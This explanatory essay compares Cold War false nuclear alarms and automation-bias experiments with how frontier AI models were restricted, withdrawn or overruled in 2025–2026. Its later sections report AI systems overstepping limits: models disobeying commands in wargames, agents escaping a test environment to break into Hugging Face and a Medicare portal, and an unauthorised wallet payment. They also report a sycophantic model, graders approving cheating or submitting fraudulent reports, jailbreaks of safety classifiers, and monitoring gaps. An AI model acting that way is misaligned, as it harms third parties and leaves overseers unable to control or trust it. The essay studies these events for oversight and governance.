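On average, the students thought that about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Their doubts did not make them check individual instructions, perhaps because the joystick kept them busy. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

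Skitka's group then tried several remedies on 144 more students, who flew alone or in pairs. It made no difference to add a second crew member, tell students that they must verify every instruction, or show the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias to students beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they still missed as many unannounced events.

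Trained pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, and afterwards said on a questionnaire that the computer's message alone would not have justified a shutdown.

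Students lost nothing by pressing the wrong button, so they could follow the aid out of habit without consequence. The experiment is good evidence of how a busy person's attention shifts from the instruments to the prompts, but much weaker evidence of what officers would do if they believed a mistake might kill millions of people. The pilots knew the real consequences of losing an engine, which makes their result harder to dismiss, but they also knew they were in a simulator.

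Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether accountability would make pilots more careful. Holding pilots accountable as part of the experiment had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This suggests that real responsibility would help an officer on duty, although careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel responsible. Pilots in the study also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there, so any officer's later account of why an alarm looked false may be unreliable.

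### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the same question using a military task much like the one SAGE's identification officers performed. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in training, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

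People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate it at 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they counted every change, including changes from wrong to right, so the rates measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

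*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores.

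The cadets also paid more attention to whether anyone had tested the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while testing made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think military education probably explains the cadets' better judgment, but say they cannot prove it. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

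Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, an unjustified reluctance to rely on a machine. The figure is probably far too high. The number of rounds they analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include many in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer and there was nothing to change.

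Still, rejecting a machine's assessment can be fatal. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, concluded that it was not.

The cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit regardless of their answers. Their results can show whether future officers weigh advice more carefully than other people their age, but they provide little evidence about how someone would act at the end of a night shift, using a system that has been right for years. The task also could not show whether cadets would miss a threat that the AI failed to report, because every participant had to identify every aircraft.

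### Why warning officers did better than the students

The students followed about two-thirds of the false instructions, while the officers of 1979, 1980 and 1983, Petrov among them, rejected their false warnings within minutes. The stakes may account for some of this difference, but the officers' machines also had a much worse record. Nearly all of the students' instructions were correct, whereas every attack warning the officers had ever seen was false. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The officers' scepticism may therefore have depended partly on how often the warning systems failed, and they might have scrutinised a more reliable system less.

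The officers also had better ways to check than the students did. SAC could telephone NORAD, where staff watched a different display. In Skitka's experiment, the second student saw the same screen as the first and also had to solve arithmetic problems. That may be why adding a second person did not help, just as a second sensor adds little when both send their data through one computer.

The experiments better match what officers did before they had finished checking. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft on false data, much as the pilots shut down an engine without the confirmation they considered necessary. But SAC's duty officer was following standing instructions. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this kind of error from automation bias, because the fault lies with the organisation that wrote the procedure. Sending crews to their aircraft was also easy to reverse, so an experiment in which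 mistakes have no consequences resembles starting a bomber's engines more than launching a missile.

The cockpit experiment also shows how often people miss an event when the computer gives no alert, which the Cold War false alarms cannot show. The students missed 41 per cent of these events, compared with 3 per cent for people who had no aid and had to keep watching. There was no similar unaided group among warning officers, because nobody could watch for missiles without machines. Officers could only compare one machine's output with another's.

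### Does an automated threat frighten people more?

Governments might also automate nuclear launch to make their threats more believable. A leader who threatens nuclear war may be bluffing, since carrying out the threat would invite retaliation, but a computer would launch despite that risk. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades NATO member Estonia in 2030, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

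Participants in all three studies first read a vague version of the warning, then read that Putin had explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country. In one version of the explicit threat, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, he had switched on an AI system that would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO attack. The 800 members of the public in the first study and the roughly 1,060 in the second each read one version of the explicit threat, while the 117 members of parliament in the third read both.

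| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it | Perceived chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, September 2023 | 12 points higher if automated | 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, 11% the other | 13 points higher if automated |
| Public, February 2024 | Higher if automated | No clear difference | Higher if automated |
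| Members of parliament, October 2024 | 39% for both | Support for defying it about 9 points lower if automated | 28% if automated, 26% if not; no clear difference |

In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz told participants that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the later studies because a real system might let someone stop the launch.

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, 35 per cent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that automation can make threats more believable or more effective in limited circumstances, and that some governments may be tempted by it. They do not recommend it, and they describe the incentive to automate as "somewhat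 limited" because the politicians found the automated threat no more believable. Oddly, the politicians were still less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about a machine, or expected the public to forgive them more easily for backing down.

The lack of real stakes matters less for this question than in the cockpit studies, because public opinion and politicians' first reactions influence governments. But a member of parliament filling in a questionnaire has no intelligence briefing and no colleagues to argue with. The experiment also put every participant on the threatened side, so it cannot show whether a Russian officer would stop the system if its sensors were wrong.

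Soviet leaders kept the Perimeter system secret, so they probably did not build it to gain the kind of advantage that Schwartz and Horowitz measured.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers have also put language models in the place of national leaders. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulations from 2024, most models escalated conflicts between invented countries, in rare cases to nuclear use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of twelve later models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, in which models sometimes disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. That would be a worse failure than any of the Cold War false alarms, because officers could override a warning computer but nobody can reverse a launch.

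In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

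In 95 per cent of the games, at least one player reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets with smaller nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a share of the games it played.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of all-out attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
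| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, by simulated accident) |

These figures may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons. Payne's scale ranks threatening an all-out attack above using tactical nuclear weapons, so a model that only made the threat would still count as having passed the tactical level.

The rules also rewarded escalation. Territory shifted towards the player who took the more forceful action, and a large enough lead won the game. In some scenarios, the model was told that its opportunity might not come again. These rules make it less surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight concession options, although Payne finds this alarming.

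GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation. The sample was also small, at 21 games, and newer models have since replaced all three. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a model by its behaviour in calm conditions. The Cold War record is limited in the same way, since the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not occur during a confrontation.

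American officials worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real attack, and one game resembled this danger. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly made threats without carrying them out. On the last turn, Gemini cited this record and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign. Payne had given each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more severe than the player intended, and such an accident turned the campaign into all-out war. Only the player responsible knew that it was an accident.

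Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with a different method. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions on what that country should do, and each model answered every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but threatening to use them 8 to 22 per cent of the time.

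The number of decisions explains part of the difference between the two studies. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of games of that length. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and reached the tactical level in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study. Much of the remaining difference could be due to rules that favoured escalation, an opponent who was also escalating, and the inclusion of threats in the count.

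The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear threats or use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so their results cannot show whether officials would be more consistent or more restrained.

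A test without real stakes could be a better guide to a language model's behaviour than to a student's, because the model would have no family or country to lose in a real crisis either. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in the Cuban missile crisis. He also warns that survivorship bias may make the human record look better than it is.

Neither study tested the task that Petrov and the officers at NORAD faced, which was to judge whether a warning of an attack was real. Payne's players never received a false report of an attack. Jensen and colleagues asked how a country should respond to a situation, and they acknowledge that their list of answers left out asking for more information. SAC did that in June 1980 when it telephoned NORAD.

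## Deployment records: frontier AI systems restricted, withdrawn or overruled in 2025 and 2026

Language models have fought nuclear wars only in simulations, but companies and governments have already had to decide whether models were safe for real use. The best-documented decisions of 2025 and 2026 concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, from two American developers, OpenAI (which runs the chatbot ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models). Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own announcements. These are good sources for dates but less reliable for reasons, because a company explaining why it withdrew a product is also addressing its customers, investors and regulators.

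### GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on Friday, and staff watched early reactions for two days before concluding by Sunday that there was a problem. That night they changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

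Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the update because its automated tests gave good results and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The user trial was unlikely to catch GPT‑4o's sycophancy because it relied on what users liked, and a model that had learned to please people would do well in it. OpenAI thinks one cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. No automated test measured sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were the only check likely to reveal it. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches, even when a model's metrics are good. In its first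 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users complained. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had grown attached to the older model's people-pleasing style. This was a milder form of the eagerness to please that had led OpenAI to withdraw an update in April. Users' attachment led the company to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers and keep it in ChatGPT for another six months.

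OpenAI announced the final removal of GPT-4o on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That percentage may understate the model's popularity if it counts all ChatGPT users, because the company had restored GPT-4o only for subscribers and most users could not have chosen it.

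OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-4o as still available through the API, which lets programmers use OpenAI's models in their own software. On 11 March, less than four weeks after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1, one of the models whose improvements had made GPT-4o dispensable.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. The company therefore gave access to eleven large organisations,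 including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and repair flaws first.

Anthropic had discussed Claude Mythos with American officials but presented the decision to restrict its release as its own. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) described the aim as giving software makers a chance to test their defences before attackers had such a tool. Willison (2026), an independent developer, agreed with the reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

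The flaws that the model found are enough to explain the decision to keep access narrow, and the April announcement does not give cost as a reason. Cost may still have contributed. After an initial free allowance, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The version that Anthropic released in June cost less than half as much, and the company still expected demand to strain its capacity.

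By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards it now described as robust enough.

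A week is too short to build such safeguards, and Anthropic had spent the previous month with twice as many people working on them. The two statements are partly compatible, because on 2 June the company wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it described the ones it released as strong but imprecise. When separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests that concern hacking, biology or chemistry, or that seem designed to copy the model's abilities into a rival, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests too, because it wanted to release the model quickly. They intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

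In this form of override, one machine sets aside another's answer without human involvement. It can fail if someone finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards. Outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would work across a wide range of dangerous tasks, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic released the model anyway, reasoning that no safeguard is perfect and that slow, costly jailbreaks would give it time to detect attackers. It also gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed.

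### The American order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, three days after Fable 5 became available, Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter containing the order gave no specific details of the danger. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

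A report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the order. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including several older and weaker ones. If so, other models could still give attackers most of what the order took away.

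Anthropic has an obvious interest in that finding, and it is also the source for the claim that government researchers tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Politico, which Bove cites. The administration said it issued the order because hostile users might bypass the safeguards. The earlier conflict may have made officials quicker to act, but the Amazon report gave them a specific concern, and they lifted the order after Anthropic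 had dealt with it.

On 26 June the government allowed a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process for doing so.

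The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
- how easily people could discover it.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point, so an agreed scale might have helped Anthropic avoid the suspension. That is a reason for someone without the company's commercial interest to help set the scores. Anthropic also promised to let the government test its most advanced models and their safeguards before release.

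### OpenAI pauses its own training

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models when they got out of their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model, never intended for release, that was running with reduced safeguards.

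OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, using the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise what this meant, and the tests resumed. An alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in, and they connected the two events the next day.

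Staff began stopping the tests on 19 July. OpenAI then quarantined the main model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results, for the newest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that this pause lasted two weeks. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, but the largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

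OpenAI already had monitors that read the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not used them on these tests. It believes the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate in hindsight, knowing what to look for.

OpenAI also now requires staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually wants such alerts to shut down the activity without human approval. Stopping first makes sense for a test, because an unnecessary shutdown would waste some time and computing, while a missed warning could allow another break-in. The same rule would be harder to apply to a product used by millions of people.

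Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was also slowing development of Astra, its next major model, because of the model's hacking ability. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI told the White House voluntarily. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for such a reason. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but weakened that promise in February.

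Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) expressed less confidence that such restraint would survive market pressure, and noted that several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left. GPT-6 Astra was the company's flagship by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), so the delay lasted ten weeks at most. The dates don't establish whether OpenAI ended it because the safeguards were ready or because waiting had become too expensive.

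### Incidents that came to light months later

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched the records of billions of earlier training and test runs for similar behaviour. On 16 September it published six cases and promised to disclose others more systematically. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that the new disclosure rules cover unauthorised actions, unapproved coordination between AI systems and attempts to evade oversight. The company also said the industry could not responsibly keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" while alignment and monitoring remained unsolved.

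A month later the total was 19. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had denied it access. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online and had no permission to use.

In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was permitted or ethical, but it went ahead anyway. These doubts could have alerted a monitor at the time, but OpenAI didn't find the 26 June payment until September.

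OpenAI also uses AI models to grade other models' work, and these graders proved unreliable. In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the agent's answers as correct. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects that graders had been rewarding cheating that they failed to notice, which would make a model more likely to cheat again. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. The OpenAI remedies that Forlini lists are stronger security, better grading, wider monitoring and no live internet access during training or tests; they do not include withdrawing a public model.

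The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June when it tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data from it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

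OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company took at least another 29 days to tell Australia, when it emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

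The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The dates largely support his complaint, since about nine-tenths of the three months had passed before OpenAI sent its email. His government has set up a taskforce and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

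Fortune (2026) pointed out in September that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models in its highest risk category to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. If Australia had imposed a 15-day limit running from 12 August, OpenAI would have missed it by two weeks.

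After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, complained that the company had refused to answer. OpenAI announced its disclosure rules less than ten days after Fortune reported this, so public pressure probably had some influence on the rules.

### Safety, cost, replacement and complaints

Several of these decisions had more than one motive. The table gives the one that the evidence supports best.

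| Decision | Who decided | How fast | What happened to the system | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | Four days after the rollout began | The previous version returned | Safety, prompted partly by users' reactions |
| Restore GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | Within the month | Paying subscribers kept it until February | User complaints |
| Remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI | 15 days after the announcement | Programmers could still use it | Replacement by newer models |
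| Restrict Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Before any public release | A version with safeguards followed nine weeks later | Safety |
| Limit Fable 5 in subscription plans, June 2026 | Anthropic | Announced at launch | Subscribers would need to pay extra | Cost and capacity |
| Suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government | Three days after release | Fable 5 returned after 19 days | Safety, though Anthropic disputed the need |
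| Pause training, summer 2026 | OpenAI | After the July break-in | Most work resumed, but the largest run stayed on hold | Safety |
| Delay Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI | Before release | It was the flagship by mid-October | Safety |
| Publish cases of misbehaviour, September 2026 | OpenAI | Often months after the event | Training and testing changed | Safety and public pressure |

Limited computing capacity was the stated reason for only one restriction. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in its subscription plans for just two weeks because it expected more demand than its computers could handle. The government's order interrupted that plan. After the model returned, most subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and then had to buy credits to use it.

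Cost probably also contributed to the retirement of GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use, which is a reason to remove an unpopular model even if nothing is wrong with it.

The developers' safety decisions mostly set conditions for using a model. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview until it had safeguards for a similar model, and OpenAI paused training while it improved security. The US government lifted its order after Anthropic had blocked the technique that prompted it. By contrast, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT because it had newer models, and it had no plan to bring them back. OpenAI came closest to shutting down a whole model for safety reasons when it quarantined the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, a model the public had never been able to use.

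## Arguments from comparison: how far the Cold War cases apply to frontier AI

Researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology have mostly overlooked the warning computers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover early attempts to control atomic energy, strategy between rival powers, international agreements and domestic safety rules. The false alarms entered the AI debate instead through Perrow's theory of normal accidents and Sagan's use of it to study nuclear forces.

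### Accident theory applied to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems might be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear plants. Nobody can fully trace how a trained model arrives at its output, and a model connected to other systems can act before anyone has time to stop it. Maas expected competition to make these problems worse, and doubted that having a person approve each action would be enough. Drawing on the defence analyst Paul Scharre, he cited the 2003 war in Iraq, when Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. He attributed this partly to operators who approved the system's requests out of habit.

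Maas also doubted that AI developers would learn much from close calls, because they might not recognise them. NORAD, by contrast, could recognise a false alarm because the attack never arrived.

He allowed some exceptions. When an AI system advises a slow institution, such as a court, people have time to notice its mistakes. In fields such as healthcare, everyone involved wants the system to be safe and has a reason to share lessons. The exception for slow institutions applied well to language models while they only answered questions, but it applies poorly to agents. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which also applies Perrow's theory, predicts that operators will understand a system less, and normal accidents will increase, as AI takes on a broader role in it.

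The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies normal accident theory to the July break-in at Hugging Face and draws a more hopeful conclusion. It compares the break-in with the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that spread out of control in November 1988 and infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. Five weeks later the United States announced an emergency response team with four part-time staff, but building an international network of such teams took until about 2005. The essay argues that society should welcome accidents that do little damage and are easy to understand, because they help it prepare for deliberate attacks.

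NORAD's repairs after June 1980 fit that argument. But Perrow's term refers to accidents that even good management could not have prevented, and the July break-in may not qualify because OpenAI had missed earlier signs and was not using its monitors on the tests. The Morris worm mostly slowed computers down, but the first serious AI accident may be much worse.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looks at the organisations instead of the machines. "Normalization of deviance" means coming to accept a breach of safety rules because it has not yet led to disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen seals in the booster rockets erode on earlier flights, but every safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. By the night before the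 launch, the engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that flying was unsafe.

Barkett and colleagues see the same shift in AI companies, which are under pressure to move fast and write and enforce most of their own safety rules. They acknowledge that they cannot prove it, because a company that keeps revising its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. They suggest using the timing of the revisions to tell which. They expect a company that is learning to revise its policy after new safety findings, and one that is lowering its standards to loosen it in response to competition. They leave that study to future researchers.

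### Objections to the nuclear comparison

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call nuclear weapons the wrong comparison for civilian AI. They prefer nuclear power as the comparison for accidents. A country that runs its reactors carelessly suffers much of the harm itself, and countries never raced to build reactors as they did to build weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless use of AI to work the same way. They leave military AI out of their argument.

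*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. Restricting a model therefore gains only a little time, which the essay recommends using to protect hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. The essay was a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify stronger restrictions.

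These are good arguments against treating an AI model like a bomb, but warning computers were not weapons. In 1980, officers had to decide whether to believe a machine and what to do while they checked. A developer with a misbehaving model faces a similar decision.

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on other grounds, arguing that history can supply useful concepts, help identify policies that are likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even where the technologies differ. That is true, but a safeguard that worked at NORAD would work at OpenAI only if the conditions that made it work were also present, and a loose comparison cannot show that they are.

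### Six conditions

The comparison with the warning systems applies to checking what an AI model has done, but not to predicting what it will do. SAC's officers could check NORAD's report against data directly from some of the sensors. Developers can often check an agent's actions in the same way, because the computers it contacts keep their own records. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Developers have no comparable check on what a model might do next. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how treaty inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from an identical-looking permitted one by measuring the neutrons it gave off. No measurement of an AI model yet gives evidence that all experts would accept.

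The officers had only minutes to decide, whereas a company deciding whether to withdraw a model usually has days. Supervising an agent step by step is harder. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the recovered records cover about 17,600 agent actions over roughly four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. Nobody could have reviewed each one carefully. OpenAI's staff had enough time to stop the campaign as a whole, but they did not know it was under way.

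SAC could reverse its precaution by telling crews to shut down their engines, but it could not have recalled a missile. Pausing an agent is also easy to undo, and it is safer than SAC's precaution, which brought the bombers closer to take-off and might have alarmed the Soviet Union. The comparison mostly favors AI, but a pause cannot recover stolen data, and a developer cannot take back published model weights from people who have copied them.

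Each government owned its warning network, and NORAD's commander could declare an alarm false for every American command post. Nobody has that authority over AI. The US order of June 2026 stopped two of Anthropic's models, while other models that Anthropic said could do the same thing stayed available. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) finds that responsibility for AI incidents is fragmented among many organisations and that the capacity to respond exists only on paper. The difference from the Cold War cases is smaller than it first appears, because several Air Force commands still shared the management of NORAD's new computers in 1991.

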